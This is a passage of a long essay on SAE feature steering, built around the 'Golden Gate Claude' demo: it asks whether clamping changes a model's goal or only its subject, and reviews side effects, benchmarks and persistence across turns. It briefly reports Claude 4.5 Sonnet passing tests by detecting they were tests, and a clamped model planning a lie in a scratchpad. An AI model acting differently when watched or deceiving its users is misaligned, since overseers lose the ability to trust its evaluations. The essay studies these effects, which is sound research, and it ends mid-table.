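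Wentworth liked the proposal mainly because it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training leaves a system with a different goal from the one its developers were training for. Choosing a good target would still be difficult. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that developers would have to repeat the edit during training, and to build the target out of the system's own internal language instead of finding it ready-made. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a later post on the same proposal, adds that a system's concepts for the things people care about could be very fuzzy.

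Commenters mostly attacked the assumption about search. One pointed to the chess program Stockfish, which combines a search that could work toward a new goal with shortcuts that help only with winning. If a programmer retargeted it to collect as many pawns as possible, its shortcuts for judging a winning move and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth argued in the same thread that some shortcuts carry over to new goals. In a maze, straight-line distance is a helpful guide whatever the destination.

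Another commenter doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it could work, but that a person with a hardwired target would be very different from a normal person and would "single-mindedly pursue that one target (and subgoals thereof)". He wanted the edit to change only the outermost search, so that the system could still set itself smaller problems.

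Golden Gate Claude also looks single-minded, but not in the way a person pursuing a goal does. Someone determined to reach the bridge would spend much of the day on bus timetables and ticket machines, and might not mention the bridge for hours. The clamped model mentioned it in nearly every answer, including many where it served no purpose. The clamp also acted on every token, whereas Wentworth wanted to change the target of one search process. Anthropic's researchers had done the first part of what he proposed for one easy concept, but their paper doesn't identify a search process in Claude 3 Sonnet that could be retargeted.

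*Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by the proposal, describes an attempt to apply it to a small agent in a toy world. The agent had goal-dependent reflexes, which the experimenters could at least partly redirect, but it had no long-range reasoning of that kind.

### A new subject for the same task

The user's request still determined what kind of response Golden Gate Claude gave, while the bridge filled in details that the request left open, such as the ingredients of a recipe or a name for a pelican. Willison's recipe was for inedible chocolate-covered bricks, but the model gave it in numbered steps, told him to enjoy the result and suggested adding dry roasted peanuts "for extra crunch". When he asked for pelican names, the model explained why its first suggestion would suit a pelican. In riceissa's conversation, it agreed to a game, took its turns and conceded when it lost.

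This is plausible because the clamp leaves the rest of the activation in place, so the user's message can still supply the information that makes the reply a recipe.

How much this proves depends on what counts as the task. Willison wanted something tasty to eat. The clamped model still wrote text in the form of a recipe, but it did not help him make a snack. The layout is also weak evidence that the model kept track of what he wanted. Nearly every recipe in its training data lists ingredients and then steps, so once it had started a recipe, it could have continued the pattern without keeping track of his request.

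The philosopher of mind David Chalmers makes a better argument in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which separates the concepts active in a system from its attitudes, such as beliefs and goals. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, he points out, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An observer who knew the full proposition would still have to find out whether the system wants it, believes it or is only supposing it.

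By this standard, "Golden Gate Bridge" is a concept, not a goal. A goal would need an outcome, such as "I cross the bridge" or "the user hears about the bridge", and something that makes the system aim at it. Chalmers discusses the bridge feature as an apparent concept, and says it is not obvious from published work that SAEs pick out goals.

He leaves the possibility open, however. Some features may encode whole propositions or attitudes, and others a trait. A "sycophancy" feature, for instance, could be active because the model is flattering someone, even if the model has no concept of flattery. The changed-subject account could therefore be right about the bridge and wrong about other features, and the examples with secrecy and addition suggest that it may well be.

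### Nanda, Casper and the replies to them

Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper each gave reasons to doubt that the demo was a breakthrough in redirecting models, though neither argued that the model had stayed on task.

Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never come across activation steering, so the idea of making a model obsessed with a bridge was new to them. He credited Anthropic for steering what he was fairly sure was the largest model he had seen steered, and for some imaginative and abstract features, such as the one for bad code. But he considered this "a difference in degree not kind".

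John Pressman, another commentator, objected to people who dismissed the research as steering vectors with extra steps. He argued that anyone who trains a steering vector imposes their own categories on the model and learns little about which categories it already had. An SAE extracts concepts without anyone listing them beforehand. Nanda agreed that the point of the paper was to understand SAEs and show that they scale to large models. The two views don't really contradict each other, since Pressman was defending the SAE's dictionary of features and Nanda was talking about the steering, which is the part the public saw.

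Casper (2024) was harsher in *EIS XIII*, published the day the paper came out. He praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but complained that Anthropic kept presenting cherry-picked examples and "streetlight demos", which show edits that researchers choose because their tool already makes them easy. The phrase refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

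Casper had published ten predictions on 5 May, 16 days before the paper. He gave a 95% chance that Anthropic would pick some features that seemed interpretable and turn them up or down while the model ran, which describes the bridge example well. Everything he rated above 50% happened and nothing he rated below 50% did, but he wrote that the paper had still underperformed, with a score of −0.74. The score equals the number of predicted things the paper did minus the sum of his probabilities. The paper did three of the ten things and his probabilities add up to 3.74, so it fell short of his expectations by less than one item.

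His list of what was missing is more persuasive than the score. In particular, Anthropic had not found and removed a harmful behaviour in a way that competed with existing methods, which he had given a 25% chance of happening. One commenter asked whether the steering examples didn't already count as a practical task. Casper replied that a proper test would fix a set of edits in advance, use SAEs to make them, and compare the results with those of fine-tuning, ordinary steering and other ways to change a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because an SAE takes so much computation before anyone can make the first edit.

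Some commenters on *EIS XIII* defended the paper. One argued that it was important to know whether the method would work on larger models, and that outsiders could not test this themselves, though they could run some of the other missing experiments. The same commenter thought striking results helped build interest in the field. Another commenter sided with Casper and wanted to know whether clamping the sycophancy features would change a model's score on a sycophancy benchmark. The paper does not report such a test.

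The objection that Anthropic chose a favorable example barely weakens the narrow claim that a clamp can make a model talk about a bridge. One case is enough to support that claim, and for a day anyone with access could check it. The objection weakens the hope of controlling models in general more, because a changed goal could be much harder to notice in a short reply than a bridge in a recipe. Casper later called the demo "an impressive feat of streetlight model editing" and said he would have preferred Anthropic to demonstrate unlearning, in which developers remove knowledge or an ability from a model.

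Nanda later moved towards more practical work. His first example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* was Anthropic's research on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had shown no misalignment in the company's tests because it detected that they were tests. This research is much closer to what Casper had asked for, since the problem came from a real evaluation and nobody had picked it to suit the tool.

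### A task in competition with the clamp

In the apple pie recipe, the model mentioned the bridge, which the user had ruled out, and then broke off with "Whoops". It is hard to see why the model would object to its own text if the user's request shaped only the form of the answer. To write "Whoops" at that point, the model must still have represented the user's instruction and related its last sentence to it. The instruction must therefore have influenced the next words despite the clamp.

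A transformer could naturally produce this kind of competition. The clamp holds the bridge feature constant, while the influence of the user's message depends on the text so far. A ban on mentioning bridges would affect the model's output much more just after it has named one than during a sentence about baking. The balance could shift from one sentence to the next, so the model might write about the coast for a while, name the bridge, apologize, and then name it again. This mechanism is only a guess, since Anthropic has not published internal measurements from the demo's conversations.

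Among people at Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues came closest to this account when they remarked on an "internal conflict" in the slur example. They did not apply the phrase to the bridge or develop it into a theory.

Their dictionary included the feature for internal conflicts from the forgetting example, so they could have explored the idea further by checking whether that feature became more active just before the model condemned itself. They report no such check. A rise would have been suggestive, but it could also have meant only that the text had turned to the topic of conflict.

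A sceptic could object that people often write "oops" after a slip and that a language model learns to do the same. This is probably true, but the model would still have to connect the slip with the rule to write "oops" in the right place. The objection is stronger against the idea that the model was trying to get back to the recipe, since the published part of the apple pie response shows no recovery.

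Competition also implies that the model should return to the user's request more often under a weaker clamp. Under a much stronger one, even the apologies should disappear, because the request would have too little influence to produce them. If the request affects only the form of the answer, there is no particular reason to expect recoveries at any strength.

### Telling a changed goal from a changed subject

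A useful definition of a goal has to rest on what a model does rather than what it says about itself. A goal is an outcome that a system's choices serve, and a system shows that it has one by changing its means when circumstances change. Chalmers similarly holds that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in a way that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. This doesn't require a mind, and he allows that a thermostat has a goal in an undemanding sense.

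He also suggests that researchers can learn what a unit represents by turning it up. If the system then mentions cats more often or goes looking for them, the unit may well stand for cats. Talking and seeking serve his purpose equally well, but only seeking counts as evidence that a clamp has changed a goal. Three kinds of behaviour would help to show that a system is seeking something.

| Test | If the clamp changed the goal | If the clamp changed only the subject |
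|---|---|---|
| New means | When a rule blocks one way to the outcome, the model finds another that works | The wording may change, but the changes serve no outcome |
| Preparation | The model takes steps now, perhaps without mentioning the bridge, that pay off later | The bridge turns up wherever there is room for it |
| Persistence | The model keeps pursuing the outcome after researchers remove the clamp | The bridge fades unless the earlier text keeps it going |

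riceissa's game is the nearest thing to a test of new means. Suppose that the model's goal was to keep the conversation on the bridge. The user's rule blocked the obvious way of doing so, and the model wrote about fog, sea winds and a bright orange color instead. These could be new means to the same end. But a clamp with no goal behind it could produce the same hints.

The opportunities the model passed up are more informative. It could have refused to play, argued for an exception or asked the user a question about the bridge. Instead it agreed every time, and when the user first proposed the game, it suggested playing with other landmarks. A model trying to keep the conversation on the bridge would have had no reason to suggest other landmarks.

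In Willison's recipe, the model did provide for one obstacle by allowing other bricks if bridge bricks were unavailable. This substitution changes the means, but it keeps the recipe and drops the bridge. The line is a joke and therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that the model was pursuing the user's task rather than a bridge goal.

The user's rule in the avoidance game does better on the same test. In the second round, when the user asked where the model was, it began by saying that it couldn't answer because that would involve the bridge. Declining was a sensible way to keep a rule that an ordinary answer would break. The model failed a few sentences later by naming San Francisco, but it had briefly chosen its words to suit the game. This is the best evidence in riceissa's conversation that the user's task still had its own influence on the model.

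Preparation is much harder to test, because the known conversations gave the model nothing to do except write replies. Driving across the bridge to spend ten dollars is a plan of sorts, but it answers the user's question in one step. The game offered a delayed reward, since the model had to hold back across ten responses to win. It managed only one clean answer to a neutral question, which suggests that the user's task had little influence on its replies but doesn't show whether the bridge had become a goal.

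The secrecy example can't replace the missing evidence about the bridge. It looks more like preparation, because the model planned a lie in its scratchpad. But a scratchpad encourages a model to write out plans, and the feature Templeton and colleagues clamped is much closer to a way of acting than the bridge is.

Nobody can apply the persistence test to the known transcripts, because none of them continues after the clamp was turned off. The clamp's effect would not carry over to a new conversation, since the clamp didn't change the model's weights. To test persistence within a conversation, a user could have pasted the clamped model's replies into the ordinary model and continued from there. But any chatbot might keep talking about bridges after reading so much about them, so the experiment would need a comparison with a conversation in which a person had written just as much about the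 bridge.

Persistence after the clamp is released would be good evidence of a changed goal, but its absence would be only weak evidence against one. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. A clamp could in principle produce a goal of the first kind, which would be real for as long as the clamp was on. System prompts work similarly. A model that stops acting as a travel agent when its developer deletes the prompt may still have planned ahead and changed its methods while the prompt was there.

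The known transcripts therefore contain no clear sign that the bridge became a goal, and a little evidence that the user's rule continued to guide the model's choices. They can't rule out a momentary bridge goal, because the conversations included almost no situations that would have revealed one.

### Four questions that divide the views

The clamp's precision matters most to anyone who hopes to control deception by clamping a feature, as Anthropic did with the bridge. That hope is reasonable if the clamp raised one concept and left everything else working. If it damaged the model more generally, the false denials and misread questions could be symptoms of that damage, and the apparent conflict between the task and the clamp might just be a model working badly. The changed-subject account also depends on a fairly precise clamp, because it assumes the model could still follow a request.

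It is also unclear why the model kept mentioning the bridge from one turn to the next. The clamp acted on every token, but after a few replies the conversation the model was reading, including its own earlier text, was also full of references to the bridge. If that text was enough to keep the subject going, a long run of bridge replies does not indicate a lasting goal. If the model dropped the subject as soon as the clamp was turned off, then the clamp had to stay on to sustain it.

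What prompts the model to notice its mistake matters most to the idea that the original request competes with the clamp. In the known bridge conversations, the model admitted its mistake only after a complaint or an explicit rule. Recovery without either would be much stronger evidence of competition. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers could find the part of the model that produces the recovery and show that the clamp alone doesn't produce it.

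The three views differ most in practice when a model acts over many steps. Suppose a company clamps the bridge feature in an agent that books travel, and a customer asks for a flight from Boston to Chicago. If only the subject has changed, the agent may write about suspension cables in its notes but still book the right flight. If the clamp has redirected the agent, it would find reasons to send the customer through San Francisco, and would look for another route there if the first flight was full. If the task and the clamp compete, the agent might choose a flight to San Francisco, notice the error before paying, and go back to searching for flights to Chicago.

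## Whether the clamp was a precise change or general damage

Anthropic called its edit to the activations a surgical change, while Jskf complained that the demo misread questions in its replies. Both could be right, because an edit to one direction in one layer can still disrupt much of the computation in later layers.

Goyal and Daumé study whether steering alters only the property that researchers intend. They require that the model stay fluent and keep its unrelated abilities, that it keep its behaviour on closely related matters, and that this behaviour persist on unfamiliar inputs. Jskf's complaint falls under the first requirement. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this for the demo, so the evidence has to come from other models and from other features of Claude 3 Sonnet.

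### An Eiffel Tower version of the demo

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), by David Louapre of Hugging Face, describes how he built the open imitation of the demo. His Llama model has 32 layers, and other researchers had published SAEs for seven of them. He found 19 features that clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower and started with feature 21576, the only one of them in layer 15. Its highest value in its training data was 4.77.

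He made his first attempts by hand. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. No single setting suited both questions, so Jskf's request for a slider seems sensible.

Louapre then ran 50 prompts at each of several strengths between 0 and about 14. Another language model, GPT-OSS, graded each answer on the tower, the instruction and fluency.

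| Strength | Multiple of the natural maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Up to about 1 | Almost the same as the ordinary model, with no mention of the tower |
| 5 to 10 | About 1 to 2 | The tower appears, while fluency and instruction-following drop abruptly |
| Above 10 | Above about 2 | Gibberish such as "E E E E E", and fewer references to the tower |

The combined score was highest at 8.5, the setting Louapre used to compare the steered model with a prompted Llama. Across 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, compared with 1.55 for the prompted model's fluency.

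These averages hide how often single answers failed. Louapre combined the three grades a, b and c of each answer with the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

The combined score is zero if any grade is zero, and otherwise at least 1. The steered model averaged 0.44, so at most 44% of its answers avoided a zero. More than half left out the tower, ignored the instruction or were unreadable.

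Besides switching from adding to clamping, Louapre improved the model's fluency by making its choice of words less random and penalizing repetition. He mentions that about 20% of prompts still had at least one zero grade, presumably after these changes.

He also steered up to eight Eiffel Tower features at once, in four different layers, but this worked only marginally better than steering one. Templeton and colleagues suspected that a single feature needs an extreme value because the features that usually activate with it are inactive. If so, raising eight together should have worked much better. The result is only weak evidence against their suspicion, because the eight features may have been redundant, or very noisy grades may have caused the search to miss the best combination of settings.

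We can't infer the usable range for Claude 3 Sonnet from the range for Llama. Anthropic's published bridge example used ten times the feature's maximum, which for Louapre's feature would be a strength of about 48. He found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and he could not explain how Anthropic had gone so high. Claude's larger size might have helped, or the bridge feature's maximum might have been small compared with the whole activation. The trade-off itself probably applied to Claude too. Batson's account of how the team chose the demo's setting roughly matches the middle row of the table.

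### Anthropic's test of side effects in 2024

The most direct evidence about Claude 3 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after the demo. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the 34-million-feature dictionary, each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They gave the steered model two multiple-choice exams, MMLU for general knowledge and PubMedQA for biomedical questions.

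At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model's accuracy stayed close to normal for all 29 features. Outside that range it fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The study cites *Scaling Monosemanticity* for how the steering works, so its strengths are probably also multiples of a feature's natural maximum. If so, the published bridge example, at 10, was well outside the safe range, and the example with slurs, at 20, was at the far end of the scale.

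This is the best reason to think the published bridge example involved some general damage, but it isn't conclusive, because the bridge feature was not among the 29 features. The public demo may also have used a lower clamp value than the paper's example.

Steering inside the safe range was also imprecise. Turning a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50% and anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature for immigration itself changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Steering can evidently cause unintended shifts in a model's opinions on other subjects even when the model still passes a knowledge exam.

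Steering with either of two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the test with little loss of accuracy. In preliminary experiments, prompts that pushed the model towards a political view had side effects comparable to those of steering. Some of the spillover may therefore come from how opinions occur together in training text, and any method of changing one opinion might cause it.

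Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) object in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that the exam results can't show that steering works between −5 and 5, because a feature with no influence on the model would pass the same test. That is a fair criticism of the exams, but the shift in answers about abortion shows that at least one feature had a large effect within that range.

### When a feature's label doesn't match its effect

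Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to repeat Anthropic's main results with Llama 3.1 8B and SAEs for all 32 of its layers. The basic demonstration worked. A feature automatically labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they turned it up, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

Other labels were misleading. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". With the feature turned down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket". A feature labelled as being about pigeons led the model to name the American robin as an example of a bird, at three strengths.

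Small changes in strength could also change the effect. A feature for coffee and health made coffee the model's favourite drink at a strength of 5. At 6 the model named hot tea first, and by 8 its syntax was starting to break down. A tennis feature changed its favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2.

Ronge and colleagues present these as warning examples and don't estimate how common such failures are. Each example is a short continuation generated with a fixed random seed. Baseball and soccer are both common answers, so almost any small disturbance might have switched the model's answer. The coffin problem is unlikely to affect the bridge feature, which responds to photographs and to several languages.

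A correct label can still leave out part of what a feature does. Researchers usually label a feature from the passages that activate it most and then steer it at one strength to confirm the label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) vary the strength, steer several features together, and compare the results with steering in random directions.

Their clearest case is a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model. It activates on passages containing disclaimers that the model is only an AI. When they pushed the feature down, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, as the label would suggest. But every reply also used a collective "we", compared with only 6% of ordinary replies, and nothing in the label suggested this effect. The text was as varied as normal, so the model had not broken down.

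A similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave a messier result. With the feature set to a high value, the model replaced many of its disclaimers with musings about contemplation, but only 12 of 96 replies were free of heavy repetition. The researchers then screened their 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other clean switch from one style to another. The text had usually degenerated by the time a feature was strong enough to change Qwen's style. Clean switches may be rare, though the screen could easily have missed them in such a small model.

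Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that standard checks for broken text, which look for loops and very short replies, miss much damage. At some settings, the model's replies passed these checks even though the variety of its vocabulary had dropped to about a third of normal. The recurring "iconic" in riceissa's conversation could be a mild form of the same narrowing. People reading a few funny replies would have been unlikely to notice it.

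### Choosing features by what they do to the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that many poor results come from steering the wrong features. They distinguish features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly promote certain words in the output. Few of the features they sampled from two Gemma models did both strongly.

Their test for whether a feature is worth trying for steering takes little compute. They first find the 20 tokens the feature's direction favours most by applying the model's final word-scoring step to that direction. They then turn the feature up while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes.

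One of their failures was a feature that detects the word "primary". At medium strength it had no obvious effect, and at high strength it made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature that promotes the word "hair" worked much better, and the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Features with a strong effect on the output were mostly in the later layers, while the bridge feature was halfway up Claude 3 Sonnet. This is not very surprising, because a layer's average is weak evidence about its best feature. Templeton and colleagues had also, in effect, applied the output test by hand, since they could see before publishing that clamping the bridge feature worked.

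Arad and her colleagues then used AxBench, where Wu and colleagues had found that SAE steering did far worse than prompting. AxBench uses the same three grades as Louapre and combines them the same way. The scores below are for Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights.

| Method | Features from layer 20 | Features from layer 31 |
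|---|---|---|
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features that pass the strictest output test, from Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE features without the test, from Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, from AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to AxBench's own SAE score. Compared with the score for their own unfiltered features, the filtered score was about 1.9 times as high in one layer and 1.2 times in the other, so some of the gain must have come from other differences in the setup. The filtered scores also seem to cover only the concepts whose features passed the test, which favors the filtered features in the comparison with other methods.

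Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) wrote a second reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the tags that users put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, then kept the best matches and chose a separate strength for each. This brought SAE steering close to the LoRA score, but prompting still did better. They consider prompting a slightly unfair comparison because the model's developers had trained it to follow instructions. That objection matters to researchers studying what SAE features represent, but much less to someone who only wants a model to mention a particular topic.

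The clearest exception so far is in Morise's *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026). He built steering vectors from 100 features each and used them to make Gemma-2-9B ask specific kinds of questions about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. The vectors beat a written instruction for five of the seven kinds, and the format of the questions stayed almost intact. But the task was narrow, since each reply was a single question, and Morise reports results at the best steering strength for each kind. In his main experiment, on Llama, fluency again fell as he increased the strength. *Mind the coherence gap*, an evaluation of Goodfire's automatic steering tool, also found that coherence was the tool's main weakness compared with prompts.

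As of 2026, prompting remains the better way to add a subject to general replies. The comparison also bears on the dispute about the demo, because these scores include fluency and following the instruction. Louapre's prompted Llama mentioned the tower reliably and still gave readable answers, so steering, rather than the odd request alone, caused the loss of quality in his steered model.

### Why an extreme value can have unexpected effects

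A feature's label is based on when the encoder activates it, but clamping the feature adds its decoder direction to the model's activations. SAE training does not measure how adding that direction changes what the model writes. That effect depends on how the later layers respond.

The later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, and ordinary text never activates the bridge feature at ten times its maximum on the word "soup". Anthropic suggests that steering may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. A layer that responds sensibly to bridge values between 0 and 8 may not respond sensibly to 80.

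Overlap between features makes this worse. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the clamp moved the activation 24 along the Alcatraz direction. A natural bridge value of 8 would move it only 2.4, which may be too little to affect later layers. Studying the passages that normally activate the bridge feature would therefore not reveal the clamp's larger effect.

A large step also weakens everything else in the activation. Llama and most other modern transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard length before a layer uses it. If the added step is r times as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, the original part keeps this fraction of its strength:

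$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

In Louapre's model, a typical activation in layer 15 had a length of about 15. His best strength of 8.5 gives r = 0.57, so the original part keeps about 87% of its size. Ten times the feature's maximum would give r = 3.2 and leave only 30%. The information about soup would then still be present, but much weaker.

This dilution can't be the whole explanation, because Louapre's model began to produce gibberish just above a strength of 10, where the original part was still at about 83%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed Qwen along random directions until the original part was down to 64%, and in 31 of 40 replies the model still wrote an intact recipe with tomato or olive oil. They then turned down three related features together, which distorted the activations by the same amount. Meaningless placeholder codes appeared in 4 of 12 soup recipes, compared with 2 of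 400 in a larger run with random directions. So the kind of damage depends heavily on which directions the researchers push along, although the random pushes also reduced the model's vocabulary variety by about a third.

The model may have misread Jskf's questions for a more direct reason. The steering in Anthropic's 2024 study affected the user's question as well as the model's answer, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. The bridge clamp did the same, so the model could have gone wrong before it started to reply. Steering only the reply might have kept the bridge in the answers with fewer misreadings, but nobody seems to have tried this with the demo.

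### How far damage explains the bridge conversations

The numbered steps in Willison's pretzel recipe don't show that the clamp left the rest of the model intact, because a damaged model can still produce an orderly layout. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up three features together in Gemma, it produced a recipe for "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup", and 58% of its replies to everyday requests failed the standard check for broken text. Turning up one of the features alone at the same setting caused no such failures. This weakens the case that the clamp changed only the subject of the model's replies.

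riceissa's conversation is better evidence for that view. A model as badly damaged as the ones that wrote placeholder recipes could hardly have followed a new game over several rounds. At the same time, the clamped model kept using the same few words, and it made false claims about its own earlier replies. The most likely reading is that the demo ran at a strength where the model was still coherent but no longer unharmed. This would fit the way Batson says the team chose the setting.

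The clamp may explain the false denial in reply 4 without any attempt to hide the habit. Because the bridge feature was equally high on every token, the model may have been less able to check which of its sentences had mentioned the bridge. However, the words themselves were still in the conversation, and ordinary chatbots also make false claims about their earlier replies. Without the same conversation from an unclamped Claude 3 Sonnet, the denials are weak evidence that the clamp damaged the model, and even weaker evidence that the model had a goal of hiding the habit.

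## What carried the bridge from one turn to the next

Golden Gate Claude named the bridge or the city in nearly all its replies to riceissa. The clamp acted on every token, which may have been enough to put the bridge into each reply without anything carried over from earlier turns.

From the second turn on, two things besides the clamp could have carried the bridge into the model's replies. One was the key-value cache, because the model had computed its entries for earlier tokens while the clamp was on. The other was the text of the conversation, which was already full of references to the bridge and was part of the input for each new reply.

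We can't tell from the transcripts how much the clamp, the text and the cache each contributed, because all three were present in every turn after the first. The transcripts do suggest that the clamp could start the habit on its own. In Anthropic's published example, a single question about physical form made the model claim to be the bridge. In riceissa's conversation, the habit was already at full strength in the first saved reply, so the text and the cache could hardly have made it visibly worse.

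### One token in a clamped model

Suppose a model has 40 layers and researchers clamp the bridge feature after layer 20. (The numbers are invented.) In the sixth turn, the user types the word "soup". Each layer computes a new vector for that token from its current vector and, through attention, from the vectors of all earlier tokens at the same depth:

$$\mathbf{h}_t^{(l)} = F_l\left(\mathbf{h}_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, \mathbf{h}_t^{(l-1)}\right)$$

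Here h is the vector of token t after layer l, and F is everything that layer does. The vectors that enter layer 1 depend only on the conversation's tokens and their order, so the output of every layer also depends only on the text up to layer 20, where the clamp sets the bridge feature to its target value.

Layers 21 to 40 receive the edited vector for "soup", along with keys and values computed from the edited vectors for every earlier token. The lower twenty layers hold the same keys and values that an unclamped model would compute from the same words. The clamp can affect these layers only by changing which words the model writes, because those words are then fed back in as input. If the model wrote "Golden Gate Bridge" in its third reply, the lower layers process the phrase like any other mention of the bridge, and attention can bring information about it to "soup".

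Suppose the researchers switch the clamp off just before "soup". After layer 20, the token's vector is the same as the one an ordinary model would compute from this conversation. In the layers above, attention still uses the altered cache entries from the first five turns. If the researchers also discard the cache and rerun the conversation through the unclamped model, only the words remain. The model would then give the same probabilities for its next word if a person had typed all the earlier replies.

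| Carrier | Where it acts | After the clamp is off | After the cache is also recomputed without the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh clamp | On each new token, at the edited layer | Gone | Gone |
| Altered cache | Through attention, in the layers above the edit | Still there | Gone |
| Bridge-filled text | In all layers, from the bottom up | Still there | Still there |

A chat service may throw away a conversation's cache between messages and rebuild it from the text. This would have made no difference to the demo, because rebuilding the cache with the clamp active would have produced the same altered entries.

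The clamp also stops the feature from rising above the target value at the edited layer, however often the bridge has come up before. The earlier text can still activate neighbouring features, such as those for San Francisco and Alcatraz, and it gives the model phrases to copy. Copying may partly explain why the model wrote "iconic" so often.

### A lasting clamp compared with one brief edit

The edit pushed the model toward the bridge again at every token, so a long conversation about the bridge doesn't show that the edit had a lasting effect. Even if each push had stopped mattering a few words later, the next ones would have kept the bridge in the conversation. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers have to stop making the edit and check what the model does without it.

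*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a test of this kind on OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The researchers steered the model towards refusing harmful requests. They always started at the last token of the prompt, with the same layer and direction, and varied how many tokens they steered. In one example they steered only that last token, and the model wrote "Sorry" and continued with a refusal without further steering. Across their tests, steering briefly gave most of the control of steering throughout, and lowered the model's score on a knowledge exam less.

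The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each duration, taking whichever gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the normal exam score. A short burst may therefore have used stronger steering than a long one. This is a sensible way to find a good method, but the comparison doesn't show how long the effect of a given steering strength lasts.

The edit to the last prompt token left behind altered cache entries for that token, in the layers above the edit, and the word "Sorry" in the reply. The word alone may have been enough to cause a refusal, since a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, cite earlier evidence that safety training mainly governs the first few tokens of a reply. One could test this by starting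 an unsteered model's reply with "Sorry" and counting how often it refuses.

Mentioning the bridge at the start of a reply doesn't settle the rest of it in this way. A recipe can mention the Golden Gate in its first line and then continue as a normal recipe. The refusal result is therefore weak evidence that briefly steering the model towards the bridge would have kept it on that subject for a whole conversation. *One Token Can Be Enough* also reports that brief steering at the start influenced the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. This is harder to explain by an opening word, although the reasoning in between could have contained some hint of the format.

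A brief edit might also have a lasting effect if the model quickly turned it into another internal change that didn't depend on the original edit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a test of this idea in which researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers between had computed from it. They tested seven directions in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, on tasks about words. In all fourteen cases, the effect on the task vanished unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when they subtracted the vector at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

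Through most of the model's layers, then, the effect depended on the added vector still being present. After researchers switch a clamp off, a new token's activation no longer contains that vector, so attention would have to carry over its effects from older tokens. This makes it somewhat less likely that a brief edit starts a change that sustains itself. But the experiment removed the vector between layers, not between turns, so it provides little evidence about how much an altered cache would affect a later reply.

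### Long conversations with the steering left on

Researchers have since steered open models through whole conversations, usually leaving the steering on throughout. These tests can't isolate a single cause for what persists from one turn to the next, but they do show what happens when the same steering is applied as the conversation history grows.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They used six opening prompts for each of five concepts, including islands and geographical locations, for a total of 30 conversations per method. Every conversation used the same follow-up questions, which suited any subject and referred back to what the model had just said, so the model could answer them only by drawing on the earlier text. Another language model graded each reply on whether it contained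 the concept and whether it was fluent.

The paper's own method takes the difference between the average activation for the concept and the average over many concepts, then removes the parts of that difference along which the other concepts also vary. The standard steering vector used for comparison is just the difference between average activations with and without the concept. RepE is an older way of extracting a direction, and Linear-AcT uses a fitted formula to change activations in several layers. The figures are percentages of replies, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three.

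| Method | Contains the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
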